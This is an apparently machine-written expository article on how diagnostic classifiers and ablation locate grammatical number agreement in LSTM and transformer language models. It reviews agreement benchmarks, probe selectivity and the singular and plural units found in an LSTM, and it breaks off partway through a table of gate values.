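# Ablation versus diagnostic classifiers for locating linguistic information in language models

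## Grammatical number as something to locate in a network

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. In the sentence "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb is plural because "boys" is plural, even though three words separate them, including the singular noun "car". A model that gets such sentences right gives "greet" a higher probability than "greets" after "the boys near the car", and does the opposite after "the boy near the car". So when the model predicts the verb, something inside the network must differ depending on whether the sentence began with "boys" or "boy". The problem is to find where the network carries this information between the noun and the verb.

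Researchers have mostly tried to locate grammatical number in a network in two ways. One is to train a separate model, called a diagnostic classifier or probe, to predict a linguistic label (here, singular or plural) from the values the network computes internally. The other is ablation, in which they replace some of those values with one meant to carry no information and measure how the network's predictions change. The two methods can point to different places in the same network, as much because of how the methods work as because of the network itself.

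Grammatical number is convenient to look for because it has two values in English, linguists understand it well, and ordinary text already contains the labels. Researchers can find present-tense verbs in a corpus and note whether each is singular or plural, without first identifying its subject.

### The number agreement task

The standard test comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* by Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016). A language model reads a sentence up to the verb, and the experimenter compares the probabilities it gives to the two forms of that verb. The model passes on the sentence about the boys if

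p(greet | the boys near the car) > p(greets | the boys near the car)

and its accuracy is the share of sentences on which the right form wins. Some models, such as the transformer BERT, fill in a gap from the words on both sides of it. For these, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, put a blank where the verb should be and make the same comparison.

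Many sentences make this too easy. In "the boys greet the guy" a rule as crude as "agree with the most recent noun" gives the right answer. An attractor is a noun between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's, like "car" after "boys", and when it is the last noun before the verb the crude rule fails every time. To control for this, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, generated sentences from fixed templates and varied the number of each noun independently. That gives four conditions, with the subject's number written first:

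| Condition | Sentence | Numbers of the two nouns |
|---|---|---|
| SS | the boy near the car greets the guy | congruent |
| SP | the boy near the cars greets the guy | incongruent |
| PS | the boys near the car greet the guy | incongruent |
| PP | the boys near the cars greet the guy | congruent |

A rule that matches the verb to the most recent noun scores 100% on SS and PP and 0% on SP and PS. High accuracy on the congruent conditions (SS and PP) alone is therefore not evidence that the network still encodes the subject's number when it reaches the verb.

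A different shortcut, "agree with the first noun", gives the right verb in all four conditions but fails on relative clauses. The next verb should be plural after "the toys of the boy" but singular after "the toys that the boy". Meaning can also give the answer away (in "the dogs near the house bark", houses don't bark), so Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, included grammatical nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously". They released their language model with the paper, and other researchers then looked for number in it.

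Scores for single conditions need careful interpretation because English plural verb forms are almost always more frequent than their singular counterparts, as Lakretz and colleagues point out. "Greet", for example, is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you". A model with no information about the subject might default to the more frequent form, scoring near 100% on plural subjects and near zero on singular ones, which averages to the chance level of 50%. So if an intervention hurts only the singular conditions, it removed either something specific to singulars or number information altogether, in which case the model defaulted to the plural.

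Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, guard against the default by scoring contexts in pairs. The model gets credit only if it prefers "is" after "the key to the cabinet" and "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". They also measure the agreement gap, the average of log(p(is) / p(are)) when "is" is correct, which can show changes that accuracy misses. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.04 to "is" and 0.01 to "are", a gap of about 1.4, and an intervention changes these to 0.03 and 0.02. The gap falls to 0.4, but accuracy does not change because the model still prefers "is".

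"The boys near the car greet the guy" and "the boys near the car greets the guy" form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the feature tested, with one grammatical and the other not. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended minimal pairs to English grammar at large, with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs generated from templates and grouped under 12 phenomena. Six of the sets test subject-verb agreement. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Since that probability covers the whole sentence, it can depend on words after the verb. A model might rate "the cats are numerous" above "the cats is numerous" because "numerous" often follows "are", even if it gives "are" no higher probability than "is" after "the cats".

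Templates hold everything constant except the feature, but *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's template-generated sentences for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues concede the implausibility, giving "Sam ran around some glaciers" as an example, but answer that both members of a pair are equally odd, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. This resolves the objection about implausibility but not the one about diversity, which is the bigger worry for anyone trying to locate a mechanism, because the parts of a network that handle one template may not be the parts that handle another.

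### The parts of a network

A network processes a sentence through a stack of layers. At each word, each layer produces a list of numbers called its hidden state. Each position in the list is a unit, or neuron, and the number in that position for a given word in a given input is the unit's activation.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads from left to right, and each layer passes its state from one word to the next. The model from Gulordava and colleagues has two such layers of 650 units each. Besides the hidden state h, each layer keeps a cell state C, which works as its longer-term memory. At word t:

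C_t = f_t ∘ C_{t−1} + i_t ∘ C̃_t

h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(C_t)

The sign ∘ means multiplication unit by unit, C̃_t is the candidate for new content, and f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates. The network recomputes the gate values, which lie between 0 and 1, at every word. If a unit's forget gate is 1 and its input gate is 0 during "near", "the" and "car", its cell value after "car" is exactly what it was after "boys". If the input gate opens at "car", the singular noun can change the stored value. An LSTM cannot look back at earlier words, so its current state must contain whatever it retains about "boys" at every step.

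A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps a separate vector for every word and updates it layer by layer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update for word i at layer l as

h_i^l = h_i^{l−1} + a_i^l + f_i^l

where a is the output of the attention heads and f (no relation to the forget gate) is the output of a small network called an MLP, or multilayer perceptron. Each layer adds to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a shared channel that does no processing of its own, a description that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still uses. Attention heads move information from one word's stream to another's. The MLP, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding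 in Large Language Models* (2025) puts it, works within the current word's stream.

The transformer predicts the verb from the residual stream at "car", the last word before it, so the plural has to get there from "boys". Yao and colleagues say that any mechanism for agreement must register the subject's number, transport it to the point of prediction, and favour the matching verb form. The plural may stay at "boys" for several layers before an attention head copies it to "car", in which case a search confined to "car" would find nothing in the early layers.

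*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that "neuron" can mean one coordinate of any activation vector, and reserves "MLP neuron" for a unit in the MLP's inner layer, before the MLP projects its result back into the residual stream. Pythia-1b, one of the open models that Yao and colleagues study, has a residual stream of 2,048 units and 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 MLP neurons. That gives 128 heads and 131,072 MLP neurons to search.

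### Three meanings of "where"

Locating the plural in a network can mean finding a layer, particular units, or a direction that encodes it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) describe the tradeoffs of each choice in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. A network has few layers, so even slow methods can test them all, but each layer holds many features, and knowing which layer holds a feature reveals little about how the network stores or uses it. Units are more fine-grained, and a researcher can test each one in a 650-unit LSTM layer individually. Testing every possible group of those units is infeasible, because there are 2^650 groups.

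A direction is a weighted sum of units. Take an invented layer of two units that has to keep apart four nouns, by number and by whether they refer to something living:

| Noun | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| cars | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| boy | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| car | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The difference between the two units gives the number of every noun without error. Neither unit does so alone, because unit 1 outputs 0 for both the plural "cars" and the singular "boy". Number is located in this layer along a diagonal direction between the two units, and "living" is located along another direction, their sum. Overwriting unit 1 would damage both properties because both directions depend on it.

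A transformer has no particular reason to line up features with single units in its residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that if one rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Each unit would now mean something else, so the original units had no special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a non-privileged basis. MLP neurons differ because a non-linear function acts on each one separately, which gives features some incentive to line up with single units but doesn't guarantee that they will. The gates of an LSTM also work unit by unit, so the same reasoning should apply to its cell state.

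There is also an opposing pressure. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has units, which the same paper calls superposition. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint trace of others, but the interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Under superposition, each feature cannot have its own unit.

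Researchers can't check every direction, because there are infinitely many. To find one, they need a tool such as a probe, whose learned weights define a direction, or a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

### Encoded and used information

Suppose the next layer of the invented network uses only the sum of the two units. The difference between them still encodes the grammatical number of every noun, and a probe would easily find it. But changing the difference while keeping the sum fixed would not affect the output.

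Number is encoded in a layer if some decoder can recover it from the activations. It is used if altering it changes the model's output in the expected way. Lasri and colleagues draw the same distinction between "spurious" and "functional" encodings, and they note that number must be encoded at some point in the model to be used there, but can be encoded without being used.

Use is a causal notion, and Mueller and colleagues give the usual measure of it, the indirect effect:

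IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input sentence, z is the activation or group of activations under study, z₁ is its natural value, and z₂ is the value the experimenter replaces it with (the "do" marks it as imposed). The measure m can be any score of the output, such as the agreement gap. Judging whether the output changes "in the expected way" depends on choosing m well. If overwriting z makes both "greet" and "greets" improbable and some irrelevant word likely, the intervention has damaged the model and we learn nothing about number.

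Lakretz and colleagues call a code local, sparse or distributed according to the fraction of active units that carry the feature. If the code is local, overwriting one or a few units should severely impair agreement, and this prediction motivated their search for number units in the LSTM. Overwriting any single unit of a distributed code may do very little. These labels describe how a feature is spread over units, and a feature spread over every unit in a layer can still occupy a single direction, as number does in the table of four nouns. A distributed code also differs from redundancy, where the network holds the information in several places and any one of them may suffice for the output.

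A probe and an ablation thus test different things about the same layer, unit or direction:

- Probe: can the feature be read here?
- Ablation: does the output suffer if this is changed?

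## How a diagnostic classifier locates a feature

To probe a language model, a researcher runs it over many sentences and saves its activations at each word. Each saved vector then gets a label. For number, every vector from "the boys near the car greet the guy" gets the label "plural", because the main verb is plural. The language model does not change from here on. Only the probe learns, and in its usual form it is a logistic classifier:

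p(plural) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state at one word, w holds one weight per unit, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training searches for the w and b that make the correct labels most probable, by minimising

−(1/N) Σ log p(correct label of vector i) + α‖w‖²

over the N vectors in the training set. The second term penalises large weights, which leaves the probe less freedom to fit accidents of its training sentences.

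For the invented layer of two units, w = (1, −1) and b = 0 would work. "Boys" and "cars" score 2, while "boy" and "car" score −2. The sigmoid turns these scores into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 for the plural. The weights point along the diagonal on which the layer encodes grammatical number.

The researcher then tests the probe on sentences outside its training set. If half of the examples are plural, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a score well above that means grammatical number can be read from those activations. Repeating this for every layer, component and word position gives a grid of accuracies, which researchers interpret as a map of where the network encodes the feature.

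If layer 3 of a transformer writes grammatical number into the residual stream, a classifier may still be able to read it at layers 4, 5 and 6, even if those layers do nothing with it. The layer where the classifier's accuracy first jumps is therefore usually better evidence of where the network computed the feature than the layer where accuracy is highest.

### A map of number in an LSTM

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) mapped the LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues in this way. They took 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. At every word they saved the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates of both layers, and trained a probe for each of the ten components. The label at every word was the number of the main verb. They tested the probes separately on sentences where the LSTM gave the correct verb form a higher probability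 than the wrong one and on sentences where the reverse was true.

| Component | Layer 1, LSTM right | Layer 1, LSTM wrong | Layer 2, LSTM right | Layer 2, LSTM wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Cell state | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

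The second layer's cell state has the highest accuracy, just ahead of its hidden state, but differences this small mean little. The test sets had between 50 and about 100 sentences each, and an accuracy of 0.9 on 100 sentences has a standard error of 0.03. Averaging over several sets and word positions reduces the error, though probably not enough to rank 0.91 above 0.90.

The gap in probe accuracy between sentences the LSTM gets right and sentences it gets wrong is much larger. It is also more interesting, because the LSTM's own predictions were not used to train the probes. When number is hard to read from the activations, the LSTM also tends to choose the wrong verb. This is only a correlation, and a sentence that is confusing in general could cause both, but a probe that picked up something irrelevant to the verb would be unlikely to produce it.

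The map does not necessarily show where the network stores the subject's number. The network recomputes its gates at every word, so they cannot carry the number forward by themselves, yet probes recover it from the second layer's gates with an accuracy of 0.86 or 0.87. The hidden state probably carries the number, and the gates contain a trace of it because the network computes them from that state. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the hidden and cell states are the most specialised for number. That fits how an LSTM works, but a difference of about five points would be weak evidence for it on its own.

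Accuracy also varied along the sentence, and was highest at or just after the subject and the verb and lower in between. The peak at the verb is not very informative, because the LSTM has just received "greet" or "greets" as input and the probe can get the number from the word form.

### Testing one word's probe on another

The dip in probe accuracy between subject and verb was puzzling because the LSTM usually chose the right verb, so it must have kept the subject's number through the intervening words. One explanation is that the encoding changes over those words, so a single probe for all words fits none of them well.

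Giulianelli and colleagues tested whether a language model encodes a feature the same way throughout a sentence. They trained a separate probe for each time step and tested each one on all the other steps. Their sentences had the subject at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6. If the encoding stayed the same, a probe trained at step 0 would also work at step 4.

In the second layer's cell state, probes trained at the subject (step 0) and the verb transferred poorly to other steps, while probes trained at steps 1 to 5 worked about equally well on all of those steps. The probe from step 4 transferred best. Giulianelli and colleagues infer that the LSTM encodes grammatical number in at least two ways, with a short-lived "surface" form around the subject and a "deep" form that lasts through the words between subject and verb. However, a probe trained at the subject can also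 rely on the identity of the noun, and this cue may fade a word later. Poor transfer from the subject therefore doesn't rule out that the deep form is already present at step 0.

The same test gave different results for sentences that the LSTM got wrong. Accuracy was already lower at the first two steps, before any attractor had appeared, which suggests that the errors stem partly from how the LSTM first encodes the subject. Just after the attractor, at steps 4 and 5, accuracy fell below chance. This suggests that the states now encoded the attractor's number, the opposite of the subject's. The paper instead concludes that the states no longer contained any information about number, but in that case the probe would have scored about 50%.

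The researchers also tested probes on components other than the ones they were trained on, all at step 4. Probes for the second layer's hidden state and cell state were largely interchangeable. This is unsurprising because the output gate in an LSTM is never negative, so each unit of the hidden state has the same sign as its counterpart in the cell state.

### Changing the activations with a probe

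So far all of this is observation. Giulianelli and colleagues went further and used their probes to alter the LSTM's activations. They paused the LSTM right after the subject, applied the probes to the hidden and cell states of both layers, and moved those states slightly so that the probes' predictions came closer to the correct label. With a logistic probe and the usual loss, the update is

h_new = h + η(y − p)w

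where p is the probe's probability of a plural, y is 1 if the verb should be plural and 0 if it should be singular, and η sets the size of the step (they chose 0.5). In the invented layer, take the state (0.5, 0.5), for which p is 0.5. If the correct label is plural, the state moves to (0.75, 0.25) and p rises to 0.62. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence from the altered state.

Agreement accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original test sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense versions. There are only 41 original sentences, so the first gain is just three sentences (35 correct instead of 32). The second gain, about 18 of the 369 nonsense sentences, is better evidence, although these are all variants of the same 41.

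The intervention had little effect on other words. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", it barely changed the log-probability of "suggests", from −5.75 to −5.69, but lowered that of the wrong form "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44. The effect also lasted, as probes at later words recovered grammatical number more accurately from the altered run, even from the gates, which the researchers had not edited.

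Giulianelli and colleagues take this as evidence that their probes find features the LSTM actually uses. It is good evidence that the LSTM's later computation responds to changes along w in the expected way. It is weaker evidence about what the LSTM does without intervention, because the experimenters supplied the correct label and the gain in accuracy comes from information they added. They also didn't test equally large changes along other directions, so it is unclear how specific the effect is to w.

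The intervention can work even if w only partly overlaps with the direction the LSTM uses. Suppose the next layer of the invented network depends only on unit 1. Moving the state along (1, −1) changes unit 1 and therefore the output, although the change to unit 2 has no effect. A successful intervention also does not show that the LSTM depends on this direction. Showing that would require an experiment that deletes it.

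### How much of the accuracy is due to the probe

High accuracy can also come from the probe's own learning. Suppose the activations at a noun encoded only which word it was. A flexible enough probe could learn from its training data that "boys" is plural, "car" is singular, and likewise for thousands of other nouns. It would score well even if the network had never grouped the plurals together.

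Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. The random tags have nothing to do with language, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

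and measured it on ELMo, a 2018 model that builds word representations with LSTM layers. They compared a linear probe with MLP probes, which have a hidden layer of their own.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task but is far better at memorising, a difference that accuracy on that task does not show. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units reliably made MLPs more selective, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not.

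Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one appears to encode parts of speech best. A linear probe tags slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to access in the first layer, which would help the probe predict the real tags as well as the random ones.

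Two papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but always has the same tag in the control task. The ideal way to solve the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it an odd comparison for a task that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which gives the language model a prompt instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper argues that using random labels does not guarantee that the probe alone is responsible for learning them.

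Other papers score probes differently. *Pareto Probing* (2020) trades off accuracy against complexity, since researchers can game a score based on either one alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how few bits it takes to transmit the labels given the representations, so a probe scores worse if it needs a lot of data or a complex model.

For grammatical number, memorisation is mainly a concern at the nouns themselves. After "the boys near the", the current word is "the", which doesn't indicate the subject's number, so the probe has to rely on information the network retained from earlier words.

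A probe can be too weak as well as too strong. For example, a layer might represent the plural by giving two units the same sign and the singular by giving them opposite signs. If all four combinations of signs were equally common, a linear probe would do no better than chance, although a small MLP could recover number perfectly. A linear probe's failure at a layer therefore means only that number is not linearly readable there.

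### Cues that come with the label

A probe learns whatever predicts the label in its training data, which may not be the feature the researcher had in mind. If most training sentences have no attractor, a probe could track the most recent noun and still score highly on similar sentences.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found a related problem in structural probes. A structural probe is a linear transformation of the hidden states, trained so that the distance between two words' transformed states matches the number of steps between the words in the sentence's syntactic tree. They trained such probes on web text and tested them on sentences written for the test. When adverbs separated the subject from the verb, as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves", accuracy on the subject-verb link fell by 0.4 once the two were three words apart.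 In sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as "keys". Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, so closeness, a useful cue in training, is misleading in these test sentences.

The probes also did worse when the noun next to the verb had the same number as the subject, whereas language models are more confident of the verb in that case. So an error by the probe may not be an error by the model. But Diego-Simón and colleagues add that some of the errors may come from the models, and that the probes still beat simple baselines by a wide margin.

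If researchers suspect that a probe relies on a particular cue, they can build a control task around that cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will recover an answer when transplanted. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes at the layers under study did better than their controls, so they must have detected more than position.

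### Features that the task does not need

A network may not use the information that a probe correctly finds in it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They trained sentence encoders only on pairs in which both sentences had a singular subject, about 102,000 pairs in all. Since subject number never varied, it could not help with the task. They then froze the encoders and probed them for subject number on other sentences, some with singular subjects and some with plural ones.

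Probe accuracy hardly depended on whether grammatical number could help with the encoder's task. With an encoder that represents a sentence by the last state of an LSTM, the probe scored 78.9% when the encoder was trained on singular-only pairs, where number was of no use, and 81.5% when it was trained on equally many ordinary pairs. With an encoder that takes the maximum of each unit over the sentence, the scores were 79.5% and 78.6%, respectively. Guessing would give 50%.

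The probe's accuracy does not come from memorised words, because the target words in its test sentences did not occur in its training data. Pretrained word vectors explain some of it. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the last-state encoder on the full task starting from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 67.5% on subject number and from 74.6% to 63.0% on tense, still well above chance. In a separate set of synthetic tasks, probes could even recover properties that varied randomly with respect to the task.

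The singular-only data probably included some plural subjects, because the rule for deciding a subject's number matched an existing set of labels only 88% of the time. The result also doesn't show that language models ignore number, since they need it to predict verbs. But it does show that a probe's success isn't enough to conclude that a network uses a feature, because the probe could read number here even though there was no reason for the network to use it.

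### Probes for grammaticality

Two studies from 2026 probe for grammaticality. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from existing text and made a corrupted copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a logistic probe to tell originals from copies using the hidden state at each sentence's last token. The probe generally worked best on the middle layers.

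The probe was trained only on these crude errors, but it transferred to subtler ones. On BLiMP, it separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own sentence probabilities did. A probe trained on English also beat sentence probabilities on most tests in six other languages, though Dutch minimal pairs were the clearest exception. The probe was worse than sentence probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that it detects something more specific to grammar than sentence likelihood. Even probes restricted to small random sets of neurons had some success, so the signal was widespread.

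Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked at where in the sentence the signal appears. They used a mass-mean probe, which needs no optimisation. Its direction is the difference between two averages,

θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

and it classifies a state h as grammatical if θ · h > 0, once the data are centred on zero. The same recipe works for number in the invented layer. The plural nouns average (1, −1) and the singular ones (−1, 1), so θ is (2, −2), which lies along the same diagonal as before.

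One study used 40 BLiMP sets that mark the critical word, where a sentence becomes ungrammatical, such as "likes" in "these dogs likes to jump". It fitted probes to the final layer of 25 models at the word before the critical word, at the critical word, and at the closing punctuation. The probes found nothing beyond noise at the word before, as expected, because the sentence is still grammatical at that point. They found a signal in all 25 models at the critical word and at the closing punctuation.

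For agreement, the classifier locates the result of comparing the subject's grammatical number with the verb's. A state can reflect that "likes" is wrong after "these dogs" only if the model has already combined this information. The signal at "likes" shows that the model has done so by the final layer, but not where it kept the number of "dogs" before then.

Li and Kim also tried each set's probe on the other 39, much as Giulianelli and colleagues did with time steps. At the end of the sentence, the share of successful combinations ranged from 8% in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, to 94% in Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out combinations from the same grammatical phenomenon lowered this share by only about 2 points on average, so the probes were not just detecting each type of error, such as agreement errors, separately. Accuracy was still 14 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena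 at the critical word, and 7 points higher at the end of the sentence.

To count as "successful," a probe had to beat probes with shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least 5 points, which is a fairly low bar. Even in five of the strongest models, successful probes averaged only 67% on English.

Li and Kim tested whether the probes were detecting improbable sentences rather than ungrammatical ones. They fitted the probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which would mislead a probe that relied on probability. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, which is good evidence that the models encode grammaticality as distinct from probability. Neither study altered any activations, so neither shows whether the models use this information when they predict a verb.

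### Does probe accuracy predict behaviour?

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers, from a search that ended in July 2025. Of the 147 probing studies whose outcomes were coded, 85% reported recovering the syntactic information they were looking for. Most of the 56 that reported where probes worked best found that it was in the middle layers. Those studies usually describe syntactic information as encoded more strongly in the middle layers, but not only there, and they differ on where the middle layers end and the upper layers begin.

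Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias may inflate the 85%. A bigger problem is that probing succeeds about equally often across phenomena, while the models' behaviour clearly varies. Models are better at agreement than at phenomena that depend more on meaning, such as the use of quantifiers. If successful probing meant that a model handled a phenomenon well, probes should fail more often where the models do. The comparison is coarse because it counts studies that report success and ignores how accurate each probe was. Graichen and colleagues still conclude that successful probing is not a reliable measure of how good a representation is or whether the model uses it. Only 19% of the studies they reviewed intervened on a model.

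Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained three kinds of probe to recover syntactic trees from 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They then checked whether models whose trees were easier to recover scored higher on BLiMP. Mostly, they did not. With the structural probe, tree accuracy explained about 5% of the variation in overall BLiMP scores, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). For subject-verb agreement, the relationship was slightly negative and also not significant.

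The exception was agreement between a pronoun and its antecedent, as in "many girls insulted themselves", where the structural probe explained 27% of the variation. But the researchers also trained a control probe to recover similarities between word vectors, which have little to do with syntax, and that probe predicted scores on BLiMP's irregular word forms. With this many comparisons, a few correlations may arise by chance.

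They then looked at individual sentences in four of BLiMP's hardest sets. For subject-verb agreement, they checked whether the probe had recovered the link from subject to verb and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

These results do not prove that readable syntax is irrelevant to behaviour, because thirty-two models are few data points for a regression and the probes were trained to recover whole trees. A model could get "the boys near the car greet" right by copying the number of "boys" to "car", without encoding a tree in a form that the probe can read. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes are unreliable on this kind of sentence. Giulianelli and colleagues' number probes did track behaviour, with an accuracy of 0.91 where the LSTM chose the right verb and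 0.65 where it chose the wrong one. Those probes predicted grammatical number, which is much closer to the choice of verb than a whole tree is, and the study compared sentences within a single model.

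## How ablating units locates a feature, and what it found in an LSTM

Ablation needs no classifier. To test a unit, the experimenter overwrites its activation with a fixed value, often zero, at every word of every test sentence and reruns the agreement test. For unit i and condition c, the result is

drop(i, c) = accuracy of the intact model on c − its accuracy on c with unit i overwritten

Repeating this for every unit gives one drop per unit and condition. A large drop means that the choice of verb depended on the unit and the rest of the network could not make up for its loss. A small drop is ambiguous, because the unit may carry no number information, or other units may carry the same information.

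Lakretz and colleagues used this method on the LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues, which Giulianelli and colleagues had already probed. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested the network on seven templates, from "the boy greets the guy" to "the boy near the car kindly greets the guy". Varying whether the nouns are singular or plural gives 18 conditions of 600 sentences each, so testing every unit means running about 14 million sentences through the network. Testing every pair of units would mean running over 9 billion.

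Ablating any unit might lower accuracy a little, so a drop needs a comparison. In a scan of single units, each unit's drop is compared with the drops from the other 1,299. For a group of units, Lakretz and colleagues ablated 1,000 random groups of the same size and counted how many lowered accuracy at least as much as the group under study. If fewer than 10 did, p < 0.01.

### Two units out of 1,300

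Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, stood out. The table gives the accuracy (in %) on the verb that follows each phrase. A dash means that ablation lowered accuracy by less than 10 points.

| Sentence up to the verb | Intact | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | 100 | – | – |
| the boys | 100 | – | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
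| the boys near Pat | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. If removing either unit had damaged the network generally, errors should have increased for both kinds of subject. The result for unit 776 is the stronger evidence, because a tendency to default to the plural could explain errors on singular subjects after removing unit 988, but not errors on plural subjects after removing unit 776.

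Neither unit mattered much when the verb came right after the subject or after one or two adverbs. Both mattered when "openly and deliberately" separated the subject from the verb. That phrase contains no noun, so the units help with distance as well as with attractors.

The paper describes accuracy on the hardest conditions as falling to around chance level, which fits 48.0% and 54.2% but not 63.7%. A network can score 50% and still retain some information about the subject. If this one had agreed with the latest noun or defaulted to the plural, it would have scored near zero after "the boy near the cars". It still preferred "greets" in 54.2% of these sentences, so something in the network continued to favour the singular. One candidate is unit 776, which was still intact and behaves differently after singular and plural subjects.

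On the corpus sentences of Linzen and colleagues, zeroing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but zeroing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect. A search using only this corpus might therefore have missed unit 988. Lakretz and colleagues give this as a reason to use carefully constructed sentences. They also report that their key findings held in models trained from other random starting points and with other settings.

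### How one unit carries number past an attractor

Ablation shows that the two units matter but not how they work. For that, Lakretz and colleagues examined the gates. The forget gate f sets how much of its old cell value a unit keeps, and the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate it adds. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, give the equations for the gates themselves:

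i_t = σ(U_i x_t + W_i h_{t−1} + b_i)

f_t = σ(U_f x_t + W_f h_{t−1} + b_f)

Here x_t is the layer's input at word t, h_{t−1} is its hidden state one word earlier, U and W are matrices of learned weights, b is a constant for each gate, and σ is the sigmoid. A gate can therefore respond to both the current word and the layer's previous hidden state.

With invented values, an ideal singular unit would process "the boy near the cars" like this:

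| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.9 |

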